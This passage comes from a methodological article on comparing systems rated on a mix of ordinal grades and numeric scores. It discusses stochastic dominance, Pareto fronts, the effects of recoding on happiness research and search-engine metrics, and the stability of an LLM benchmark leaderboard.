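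The gain can also be tiny. If reviewer 2 adds 100 instead of 1, the rule is right only 50.002% of the time. If both reviewers are well calibrated and report true values, choosing the higher score is always right, but the randomised rule is right only 67% of the time in this example.

The result therefore disproves the claim that ratings on unknown scales contain no information beyond their order. It is much weaker support for using those ratings in practice, and keeping only the ranks may still be sensible when distortions are large. It also gives no reason to average accuracy with style, because the two have no shared true value to estimate.

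### Testing for a single quality

A model that supplies the common unit can still make predictions that the data contradict. *Modeling Preferences* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2023) replaces the Mallows part of the earlier model with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that handles rankings of more than two proposals. Proposal j's strength is −θpⱼ, so rankings depend on the differences between qualities as well as on their order. If θ is 10, for example, a quality difference of 0.1 gives the better proposal a 73% chance of ranking higher. The same θ applies to every pair, so an even split of rankings for a pair with that difference would be evidence against the model.

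Pearce and Erosheva check the model's predictions of three quantities: each item's mean rating, the variance of its ratings, and the share of judges who rank one item above another. If a scale has too many steps for the judges' precision, the ratings should vary more than the model predicts. For the 18-proposal panel, they found the observed variances roughly centred on the predicted values.

The model can also fit poorly when people have different tastes. In a survey of 5,000 Japanese adults, ratings of sea urchin sushi peaked at both the best and the worst grade, and the coin-toss distribution can't produce two such peaks from a single quality. Pearce and Erosheva's later model allows for groups with different preferences, and they found eight groups when they fitted it to the survey.

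Comparing the joint fit with separate fits tests the assumption more directly. In the example with X and Y on the five-point scale, the scores favour one proposal and the rankings the other. Allowing the scores and rankings to have different orders improves the fit by a factor of only 1.6, which could easily be chance. With 100 judges and the same proportions, the factor is 119, too large to attribute to the extra flexibility. Yet the joint model would then give odds of about two million to one in favour of X, so more data can produce near-certainty about the winner while also showing that the model is wrong.

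Now suppose that X and Y are translations, and that the scores measure errors while the rankings measure style. The joint model would still produce one order, but it would depend on how many people did each task. With ten rankings, X comes first if there are ten sets of scores, but Y comes first by 17 to 1 if there are 100. Giving more weight to the larger sample is right when both samples measure one quality, but here it would make style count for less because more people checked for errors.

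Researchers who value health states have faced this choice with the EQ-5D-5L, a health questionnaire. They collect two kinds of answer. Time trade-offs weigh a health state against length of life, and *Valuing health‐related quality of life* explains that they give values anchored at 0 and 1. Choices between two states give only relative values. For Romania, *EQ-5D-5L* reports that the two kinds of answer agreed strongly and estimates one set of values from both. In Sweden, the choices produced more inconsistencies than the trade-offs, and combining the data didn't remove them. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* therefore rejects the combined model, adding that no theory justifies mixing the two types of data.

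The same question arises when language models act as judges. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), a judge can give one response a lower score than another, yet prefer it in a direct comparison. A single reversal may be random. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) defines consistency as the stability of a judge's verdicts and scores over repeated trials. If a reversal persists over many trials, random error can't explain it, and scoring and direct comparison may be measuring different things.

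None of these tests can prove that there is only one attribute. Accuracy and style may rank a set of systems identically because the larger models are better at both. A joint model would then fit well until someone added a system that was accurate but clumsy. Evaluators also need to check what each instrument asked people to judge. Gallo and colleagues report that reviewers on the grant panels scored scientific merit but ranked the proposals they wanted to see funded. The reviewers also saw the panel's average scores before ranking, so the rankings may partly repeat the scores instead of adding independent evidence.

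If the attributes differ, a statistician can model how they are related without treating them as one. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra, 2026) does this for ratings of language models' responses on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. It analyses the ratings jointly as ordered grades, without first reducing them to wins and losses.

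## Comparing systems without merging their scales

When score and grade measure different attributes and nobody can justify a value for a grade step, an evaluator can report the two separately. In the running example, the evaluator would publish each system's automatic score and grade, and rank two systems only if one dominates the other. A, B and C would then rank above D but would not be ranked against one another. They form the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system dominates.

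C is better than D for every reader who wants higher scores and better grades, but it is better than A only for readers who think that two grade steps are worth more than 20 points of automatic score. A report that publishes only dominance comparisons, like the one between C and D, gives up a complete ranking and so avoids the impossibility theorem for independent scales. Whether one system dominates another also doesn't depend on which other systems are in the comparison. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, recommend avoiding aggregation unless the problem supplies a natural way to do it. They want comparisons to use all available information but leave systems unranked where the evidence is unclear.

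Unranked systems are not tied. If A and C were tied, raising A's score from 80 to 81 would put A ahead. Instead, the two remain unranked because C still has the better grade. The data therefore don't justify listing A, B and C as "joint first" on a leaderboard.

### Results that vary across tasks

A system that does better on most tasks may do worse on a few, so requiring dominance on every task would leave most systems unranked. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, illustrate this with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They give accuracy and training speed on four data sets:

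| Data set | Classifier C2 | Classifier C3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

Each classifier does better on two of the four data sets. But C3 has the same four results as C2 in reverse order, except that 0.99 replaces 0.96, so C3 has better results overall if the data sets count equally.

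Comparing collections in this way assumes that a given value means the same on every task, but an accuracy of 0.85 on an easy data set may be a worse result than 0.75 on a hard one. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues accept that values must be comparable across tasks, and believe evaluators can achieve this if they specify the problem in enough detail.

To compare collections of results on mixed scales, the researchers use a preference system, which records what the evaluator knows about the results in two relations:

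- **Order.** One result is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every metric. For example, a score of 80 with a good grade is better than a score of 70 with a fair grade.
- **Differences.** One improvement is at least as large as another if it adds at least as much on every cardinal metric and its change in grade covers the other's. Going from 70 and fair to 80 and excellent is a larger improvement than going from 60 and fair to 65 and good. The steps from fair to good and from good to excellent can't be compared, because neither covers the other.

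A coding u now assigns one number to each complete result, such as "80 and good". It respects the preference system if better results get higher numbers and larger improvements get larger differences. System X dominates system Y by generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) if

E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)]

for every coding that respects both relations. E[u(X)] is the expected value of X's coded results, which in a sample is their mean across tasks. The GSD-front contains every system that no other system strictly dominates in this sense.

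There are infinitely many such codings, but the evaluator only has to find the one least favourable to X. Both relations can be written as linear inequalities between the numbers, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find this coding. If X's mean is at least as high as Y's under this coding, X dominates Y.

### An example with a score and a grade

Three systems each translate the same four texts. Every translation gets an automatic score out of 100 and a grade.

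| System | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Mean score | Good or better | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95, excellent | 90, good | 75, good | 40, fair | 75 | 75% | 25% |
| Y | 80, good | 75, good | 65, fair | 60, fair | 70 | 50% | 0% |
| Z | 85, excellent | 80, excellent | 65, fair | 58, fair | 72 | 50% | 50% |

The difference relation restricts the codings considerably. Ten extra points within a grade must add the same amount wherever they occur, and a step from fair to good must add the same amount at every score. If every combination of score and grade is possible, each coding therefore has the form

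u = b × score + c(grade)

where b is positive and c is any increasing coding of the grades. Let p again be the value of the step from fair to good, and q the value of the step from good to excellent. The differences in expected value are

- X over Y: 5b + 0.25p + 0.25q
- Z over Y: 2b + 0.5q
- X over Z: 3b + 0.25p − 0.25q

The first two are positive for all positive b, p and q, so X and Z both dominate Y. The third can have either sign, so X and Z are unranked. In general, with one score and one grade, a system dominates another exactly when its mean score is at least as high and its share of results at or above each grade is at least as large.

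The method lies between two familiar ones, and what the evaluator knows about differences determines how close it comes to each:

- **Order alone.** If the automatic score is also only ordinal, the difference relation is empty, and GSD becomes ordinary first-order stochastic dominance. X no longer dominates Y, because X's lowest score is 40 and Y's is 60. A coding that makes scores below 60 almost worthless puts Y ahead. Z loses its advantage over Y for a similar reason, and all three systems are unranked.
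- **Complete information on differences.** If the evaluator also knows how all differences compare, including those between scores and grades, only one coding remains, apart from its zero and unit. GSD then compares means on that scale. If a grade step is worth 5 points, for instance, the means are 80 for X, 77 for Z and 72.5 for Y, which gives a complete ranking.

Assuming that a grade step has the same value at every score is a strong assumption. For example, a reader may care about elegant style only if the translation is accurate. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables with Locally Varying Scale of Measurement*, give the product of two metrics as an example of a permitted coding, but it violates their own definition because going from grade 1 to grade 2 adds 1 at a score of 1 and 2 at a score of 2. An evaluator who wants to allow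 such interactions can use order alone, but this leaves more pairs unranked.

### Testing whether a system is in the front

Four texts are too few to show how the systems would do on others. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues therefore developed a permutation test, which estimates how large a difference chance could produce by shuffling the results. For two systems it works as follows:

1. Scale all codings to run from 0 to 1. Find the one that is least favourable to X in comparison with Y, and record X's mean minus Y's under this coding.
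2. Pool the results of both systems, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes and repeat the calculation. Do this many times, for example 1,000.
3. If the observed difference is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, reject the hypothesis that Y dominates X.

Rejecting the hypothesis that Y dominates X doesn't establish that X dominates Y, since the two may be unranked. The researchers would have preferred to test for dominance directly, but they would then have had to reject the hypothesis that X does not dominate Y. That hypothesis covers too many situations for them to identify the hardest one to rule out. In one application, they compared the income, health and education of 100 men and 100 women from a German survey. They rejected the hypothesis that women were at least as well off as men under every coding, but only after excluding codings that barely separate better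 results from worse ones. This is weaker than showing that women were worse off under every coding.

To test whether a system belongs to the GSD-front, the evaluator compares it with every rival and concludes that it does if all the tests reject dominance by the rival. The tests assume that the tasks are a random sample, which is doubtful for most benchmarks. The 2024 paper therefore also calculates how many tasks could come from an arbitrary source before the result stops being significant.

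### Human and machine-written text

In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the method to one automatic score and two sets of human grades. They collected six continuations for each of 50 prompts from Wikipedia and news articles. One was the original human text, and the language model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the other five, each with a different decoding strategy (a procedure for choosing the next word from the model's probabilities). Two of the paper's authors graded all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The automatic score, Q\*Text, combines measures of predictability, coherence and diversity.

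| Source of text | Mean Q\*Text | Mean grade, reader 1 | Mean grade, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Top-k sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Top-p sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

All five tests were significant at the 5% level, so Garces Arias and colleagues concluded that human text is in the GSD-front. This means that none of the decoding strategies dominates human text, but they stress that it doesn't make human text superior in an absolute sense. The conclusion is modest, given that human text has the highest mean in every column. It is also fragile, because the result remains significant only if at most one of the 50 prompts comes from an arbitrary source.

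As with A, B and C, none of the three sampling strategies dominates another in this sample. Temperature sampling has the highest mean Q\*Text and top-p sampling the lowest, but both readers' mean grades put them in the opposite order. Temperature sampling can't dominate top-p sampling, because its mean grades would then have to be at least as high under every increasing coding, and they are lower under the 1 to 5 coding. Top-p sampling can't dominate temperature sampling, because its mean Q\*Text is lower. The same reasoning applies when top-k sampling is compared with each of the other two.

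GSD avoids weighting Q\*Text against the grades, but it still depends on the weights within Q\*Text. Q\*Text is a weighted average of three measures, with penalties for extreme values, and GSD treats differences between Q\*Text scores as meaningful.

### Choosing between unranked systems

A list of three systems is of limited help to a translation agency that needs one, and such lists can be long. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues compared seven classification methods on the OpenML collection, using the same three metrics that Gordienko and colleagues used there. They treated training and prediction time as ordinal because both depend heavily on the computer used. The Pareto front contained all seven methods, while the GSD-front of the sample contained only random forests, single decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. Single decision trees dominated the other four methods, but no other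 method dominated another, so 17 of the 21 pairs remained unranked.

Some pairs of systems can remain unranked even when differences on every metric are meaningful. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets by three measures of predictive quality, all of which they treated as cardinal. Gradient boosting dominated all the others in the sample. To rank more pairs, they excluded codings in which any strict difference was smaller than a chosen threshold, but two pairs remained unranked at every possible threshold.

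Jansen and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. They say a GSD analysis is meant to check whether a new method could improve on existing ones, rather than to identify the best method. This answers the objection for someone screening new methods, but a buyer still has to choose a method.

An evaluator who can't state an exact exchange rate between two scales may still be able to narrow the range of weights by ruling out extreme ones. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) develops this idea for comparisons between people and credits Amartya Sen with first suggesting it. Someone healthy and safe is clearly better off than someone suffering in a concentration camp, even though it may be impossible to say which of two comfortable people is happier. Pivato shows that even very weak assumptions of this kind can reduce the Pareto front to a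 relatively small set of options.

In the running example, suppose every acceptable reader values the step from fair to good at 12 to 40 points of automatic score, and the step from good to excellent at 5 to 30 points.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Range of the lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | p − 10 | 2 to 30 | B ranks higher |
| C over B | q − 10 | −5 to 20 | Unranked |
| C over A | p + q − 20 | −3 to 50 | Unranked |

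A can no longer come first, although B and C remain unranked. The evaluator only has to check the ends of the ranges, because each lead rises steadily with p and q. Some comparisons need even less information. In the example with four texts, X beats Z unless the step from good to excellent is worth at least 12 points more than the step from fair to good. If the steps are equal, X wins however many points each step is worth.

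The ranges can come from people's own judgements. In the deck-of-cards method, people place blank cards between levels, using more cards for larger gaps. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) extends the method to people who can give only a range for a gap, or only the range's upper or lower limit. A linear program then searches for numerical values that fit their answers.

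Like an exact weight, a range adds a value judgement to the data, but a less specific one. Conclusions based on the range apply only to readers whose values lie within it. Someone who values the step from fair to good at 5 points has no reason to accept that B is better than A.

**Setting minimum thresholds.** An evaluator can also sort systems into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes a general rule of this kind. For each metric, the evaluator specifies which levels are acceptable, and then which sets of metrics are sufficient. A system passes if the metrics on which it is acceptable form a sufficient set. Suppose the acceptable levels in the running example are a score of at least 60 and a grade of good or better:

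- If both metrics are required, B and C pass, while A fails on the grade and D fails on both.
- If either metric is enough, A, B and C pass.

As with counting how many standards each system meets, the evaluator needs no exchange rate but has to justify the levels and the sufficient sets. A small change to a threshold can change which systems pass. If both metrics are required and the minimum score rises from 60 to 61, C fails despite its excellent grade. The rule also ignores differences among the systems that pass, so it may leave several to choose from.

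Thresholds are easiest to defend when they come from the task. If a hospital can't publish a leaflet with more than a certain number of errors, better style can't compensate for exceeding that limit. But if more errors only mean more editing, a fixed limit could exclude the system that is cheapest overall.

**Leaving the last step to the user.** The evaluator can publish the scores in separate columns, remove systems that others dominate, and let each user weigh the rest. Pivato describes a similar view, associated with Lionel Robbins, that economists should recommend only policies that make some people better off and nobody worse off, and should treat any other choice as a political question.

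Reporting scores and grades separately adds nothing to the published data, but each user then has to decide, deliberately or not, how large a difference in score offsets a difference in grade. Users who glance at the table and pick the system that looks best also make this decision, but without stating it or applying it consistently.

A benchmark can make this step explicit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a framework in which the benchmark specifies a family of weights and users choose from it when they compare models. With ordinal grades, users would also need to state the value of each grade step. An agency that has timed its editors could then enter 5 points per grade step and select system A, while another enters 50 and selects system C from the same published results.

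## How often the scale assumption changes a conclusion

In the artificial running example, an agency that enters 5 points per grade step chooses a different system from one that enters 50. In published data, the share of conclusions that depend on the scale ranges from almost none to more than half. The share depends on what counts as a changed conclusion, how extreme the recoding may be, and how much the metrics disagree.

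### Respacing search-engine scores

Ferrante and colleagues tested their objection to reciprocal rank and similar measures on data from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference. They used three rounds, with 129, 75 and 72 search systems and 50 queries each. For 11 versions of seven measures, they replaced the attainable scores with evenly spaced ones and ran eight significance tests on every pair of systems with both sets of scores. On average, the replacement changed 25% of the decisions about whether two systems differed significantly.

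That percentage is the number of pairs whose verdict changed, divided by the number that were significant at first. It can therefore exceed 100%, and it is higher than the share of all pairs whose verdict changed. The table shows some results from the round with 75 systems, which form 2,775 pairs. Analysis of variance compares the means of all the systems at once.

| Measure | Test | Significant at first | Lost significance | Gained significance | Changes per significant pair | Changes per pair |
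|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | Sign test | 1,305 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Reciprocal rank | t-test | 1,517 | 455 | 180 | 42% | 23% |
| Reciprocal rank | One-way analysis of variance | 285 | 203 | 2 | 72% | 7% |
| Recall | One-way analysis of variance | 69 | 0 | 385 | 558% | 14% |

The sign test uses only order, so respacing doesn't affect it. The other rows count pairs of systems that crossed the threshold for significance, whether or not the systems changed order. Changes in order were less common. For reciprocal rank, the Kendall correlation between the system rankings before and after respacing ranged from 0.67 to 0.94, depending on the round and the number of results per query. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.67 means that about one pair in six changed order.

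The 558% figure for recall measures the difference between recall and precision and has little to do with spacing. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, so its scores for any one query are already evenly spaced. Replacing each score with its rank among the attainable scores is equivalent to counting the relevant documents found, which is what precision does when every system returns the same number of results. After the replacement, recall gives 69 + 385 = 454 significant pairs, the same number as precision gives in the same test.

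Critics make the same objection to respacing in general. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) points out that evenly spaced reciprocal rank is equivalent to the position of the first relevant result. A drop from position 99 to 100 is then as bad for a user as a drop from 1 to 2, which the paper treats as implausible. Ferrante and colleagues defend equal spacing in *Response to Moffat's Comment* (2022). Whoever is right, a changed verdict shows only that two measures disagree, not which one is wrong.

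One comparison in the data does isolate the effect of spacing. Rank-biased precision gives credit for every relevant result, and each position counts for a fixed fraction p of the one above it. Any two result pages have the same order at p = 0.3 as at p = 0.5, but only the scores at p = 0.5 are evenly spaced. With 30 results per query, switching from 0.3 to 0.5 reversed the order of about 2% of system pairs and changed whether the t-test found a significant difference for 5–7% of all pairs. However, the two versions can also represent different users, since someone with p = 0.3 cares more about the first result.

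### False alarms, misses and reversals in ratings

Psychologists rarely treat ratings as ordinal when they analyse them. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to ordinal methods, reports that Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed 68 psychology articles with ordinal data and found that all of them used a metric model, meaning a method such as the t-test that treats grades as measurements. Their paper, *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, also compares metric models with the ordered-probit model, which assumes that raters' opinions are normally distributed on a continuous scale and that cut-offs on the scale determine which grade each rater gives.

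Liddell and Kruschke (2018) found that metric models, which treat ordinal ratings as cardinal, can show differences that don't exist, miss differences that do, and reverse the order of two means. For one pair of films, a metric model and an ordered-probit model gave clear differences in opposite directions, and the ordered-probit model fitted the ratings much better.

All three errors can arise when opinions vary more about one film than about another. Suppose raters use five grades, with cut-offs at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on the opinion scale, and opinions have a standard deviation of 2 for film X and 1 for film Y.

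| X's mean opinion | Y's mean opinion | X's mean grade | Y's mean grade | Error if mean grades stand for mean opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.97 | 4.32 | False alarm |
| 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.23 | 4.32 | Reversal |
| 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.32 | 4.32 | Miss |

Raters who love X can't give it more than a 5, but those who dislike it can choose from four lower grades, so the cap understates support for X more than support for Y. Collecting more ratings only makes the t-test's wrong result more statistically significant.

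The ordered-probit model corrects these errors only if opinions really are normally distributed on the scale that matters. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that its conclusions can also be reversed by recoding. Suppose we replace every opinion h by −e^(−ch), with c positive. This preserves the order of all opinions but makes each step up the scale worth less than the one before. If a group's opinions are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its new mean is −e^(−c(μ − cσ²/2)), so groups now rank by

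μ − cσ²/2

In the second row of the table, X gets 5 − 2c and Y gets 4.5 − 0.5c. Y scores higher than X once c exceeds 1/3, where each step is worth 28% less than the previous one. If the group with the lower mean has the larger variance, e^(ch) reverses the order instead. A reversal is therefore always possible unless the means or the variances are equal.

### How much recoding the happiness findings can take

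Bond and Lang applied this criticism to nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of age, marriage and children, and comparisons between countries (listed in a companion paper, Bond and Lang 2018). In all nine, the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups by average happiness without assuming how happiness is distributed.

Their result establishes that a reversal is possible, but some recodings are much less believable than others. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, calculated how extreme the recoding must be in one of Bond and Lang's examples. Between 1973 and 2006, Americans told a national survey whether they were not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. As income per person rose, the shares at both extremes fell. The effect on mean happiness thus depends on how the two steps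 compare:

| Coding of the three answers | First step divided by second | Effect of income on the mean | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −0.028 | No |
| 1, 2, 2.47 | 2.11 | 0.000 | No |
| 1, 2, 2 | Infinite | +0.025 | No |
| 1, 2, 5.43 | 0.29 | −0.158 | Yes |

The effect is the change in mean happiness when the natural logarithm of income rises by 1. It becomes positive if the step up to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", which Kaiser and Vendrik concede may be plausible. But no coding makes the positive effect significant, even if "pretty happy" and "very happy" count the same. Bond and Lang obtained a significant reversal with a method that lets happiness change with income among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative when recoding alone can't produce them.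 In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) extended the test to most of the wellbeing research published in leading economics journals over fifteen years. They reproduced 1,601 regressions from 72 papers, with 3,163 estimates of main interest. For each estimate, they searched for the least uneven coding that would reverse its sign. They also ran an experiment on how people use these scales and found only mild departures from even spacing. They used the upper estimate from this experiment as the limit of what is plausible.

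About 60% of the estimates could change sign if any increasing coding is allowed, and about 20% could if the coding must stay within the plausible limit. These are the shares of estimates that at least one allowed coding would reverse, so they don't imply that 20% of the findings are wrong.

Other conclusions were more or less fragile than the sign:

- Of the estimates that were originally significant at the 0.1% level, roughly 94% stayed significant at the 5% level under every increasing coding. Those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were highly vulnerable, even to plausible codings.
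- The effect of unemployment relative to that of income could vary by a factor of ten under plausible codings. Governments use such ratios to put a monetary value on wellbeing, so a policy can depend on the coding even when nobody doubts that unemployment makes people unhappy.
- Findings from natural experiments and similar designs were less likely to reverse.

Kaiser and Lepinteur found similar patterns in 411 regressions on other attitudes, such as trust and willingness to take risks. All these figures depend on the assumption that respondents use the scale in the same way. The plausible limit is also based on people's ratings of wellbeing, and a language model that grades answers from 1 to 5 may space its grades quite differently.

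### A leaderboard that hardly moves

Recoding and reweighting have much less effect in *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 language models on 800 financial tasks that require software tools. Three of its nine metrics, including step efficiency, which rewards short solutions, are algorithmic and run from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the other six from 1 to 5. The overall score is the average of all nine metrics, with the grades first divided by 5.

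Cao and colleagues tried three other ways of combining the metrics. They gave the algorithmic and graded metrics equal total weight, split the metrics into three equally weighted groups, and took the median of all nine. Each method swapped only Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked eighth and ninth with scores of 0.589 and 0.585. Leaving out one metric at a time never swapped more than one pair of models, but leaving out step efficiency changed the top five by swapping Kimi 2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which ranked fifth and sixth with scores of 0.643 and 0.639.

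None of these checks recodes the grades, but the published means are enough to test every evenly spaced coding. Let a be the sum of a model's algorithmic scores, g the sum of its six mean grades, and w the value of one grade step. Models then rank by

a + wg

Dividing grades by 5 sets w to 0.2. Converting a grade of 1 to 0 and a grade of 5 to 1 sets it to 0.25. Two models tie when w equals the first one's lead on a divided by the second one's lead on g:

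| Ahead on algorithmic scores | Ahead on grades | Lead on a | Lead on g | Value of w at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.090 | 1.04 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.095 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Kimi 2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.086 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The whole published order holds for any w between about 0.14 and 0.34, which includes 0.2 and 0.25. Giving the two kinds of metric equal total weight has the same effect as setting w to 0.1, which is below that range, so it swapped the pair in the second row. Claude Opus 4.6 stays first for every positive w because it has the highest a and the highest g.

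Average rank has a larger effect. It reverses the order of the models in ninth to eleventh place, which are DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 mini and OSS-120B. Step efficiency alone gives OSS-120B a ten-place advantage over DeepSeek V3.2 (second versus twelfth).

The choice of judge also mattered slightly more than the choice of weights. When DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the same answers, two pairs of models swapped ranks, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in second and third place. An evaluator who checks the weights but uses only one judge may overlook the larger source of uncertainty.

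The result doesn't extend to leaderboards in general. The 13 models' scores range from 0.412 to 0.788, and small changes could swap many more pairs in a table of near-equal models. The calculation above also doesn't cover uneven codings, which require the number of answers with each grade.

### Why some rankings are stable

Comparisons of countries are far less stable. *Composite environmental indices* (Stevens et al., 2023) compared the ranks of 114 countries on ten indices, with ranks rescaled to 0–100. New Zealand's rescaled rank varied by 89 and Niger's by 94. The 2018 Environmental Performance Index had a Kendall correlation of −0.48 with the ecological footprint per person.

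Most of this instability comes from the choice of indicators. New Zealand and Germany did best on indices that include human health, welfare or policy, while Mongolia and Niger did best on indices limited to the natural environment. Method matters less here. New Zealand's position is 21 on one index and just over 90 on another, although both derive their weights statistically.

Weights can still matter a lot within one index. Stevens et al. cite a 2022 analysis by Pinar, who found that alternative weights would move 67 countries by at least 30 places on the Environmental Performance Index. In the 2010 index, countries that did well on environmental health tended to do worse on ecosystem vitality (Kendall correlation −0.22). When components conflict like this, many comparisons depend on the weights. In *FinTrace*, by contrast, the same four models occupy the top four places on all six graded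 metrics, so reweighting those metrics cannot move any other model into the top four on grades.

In all these cases, changing the weights while keeping them positive can reverse the order of two systems if and only if each system leads on at least one metric. How far the weights must move depends on how close the two weighted totals are at the start, which is why the pairs that swapped in *FinTrace* were mostly close ones.

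Recoding also can't reverse the order of two systems' mean grades if one system stochastically dominates the other. Dominance tends to fail when the spreads are unequal, because the system with more varied grades often has both more top grades and more bottom ones. In the film example with mean opinions of 5.0 and 4.5, 60% of raters give X the top grade, compared with 50% for Y. But only 77% give X at least a 4, compared with 84% for Y.

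Kaiser and Lepinteur prove the equivalent result for regressions. An estimate keeps its sign under every coding that gives higher grades higher numbers if and only if it has the same sign for every split of the answers into high and low grades.

### A recoding check

These conditions give readers a way to test a published comparison without knowing the correct coding. Suppose two systems receive grades from 1 to 5 with the following distribution:

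| Grade | X's share at or above | Y's share at or above | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% | +5 points |
| 3 | 85% | 78% | +7 points |
| 4 | 60% | 58% | +2 points |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

With equal steps, X has the higher mean grade, 3.60 against 3.56. The check then has four steps:

1. **Compare the shares at every cut.** If one system leads or ties at all of them, no increasing coding can put it behind. Here Y leads at the top grade, so the order depends on the coding.
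2. **Find the coding that produces a tie.** X's leads at the lower cuts add up to 14 points and Y's lead at the top is 10. If the other steps are equal, the systems tie when the step from 4 to 5 is worth 1.4 times as much as each of them. A reader who thinks an excellent answer is much better than a good one should prefer Y.
3. **Find the exchange rate that produces a tie.** If the composite also includes a score, divide one system's lead on the score by the other's lead on the coded grade. In the running example, A and B tie at 10 points per step. Then double the weight of each metric in turn, and leave each one out, to see which other pairs change places.
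4. **Report which orderings survive.** An evaluator can state the range of codings and weights, list the pairs that keep their order throughout, and give the tie point for every other pair. For *FinTrace*, the report could state that Claude Opus 4.6 is first at any value of an evenly spaced grade step, and that Gemini 3 Flash is ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 only if a step is worth more than about 0.14.

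The evaluator should also repeat the significance test under each coding, since a lead can keep its sign but become too small to distinguish from chance. Kaiser and Lepinteur offer early versions of software that searches for the least uneven coding needed to change a regression coefficient's sign or significance.

Choosing the range of codings is a judgement, and a narrow range can make any ranking look stable. Evidence about how judges use the grades, like Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiment, is a better basis for that choice than the evaluator's intuition. Readers can run the first two steps themselves only if the evaluator publishes how many answers received each grade, because systems with the same mean grade can have very different distributions of grades.
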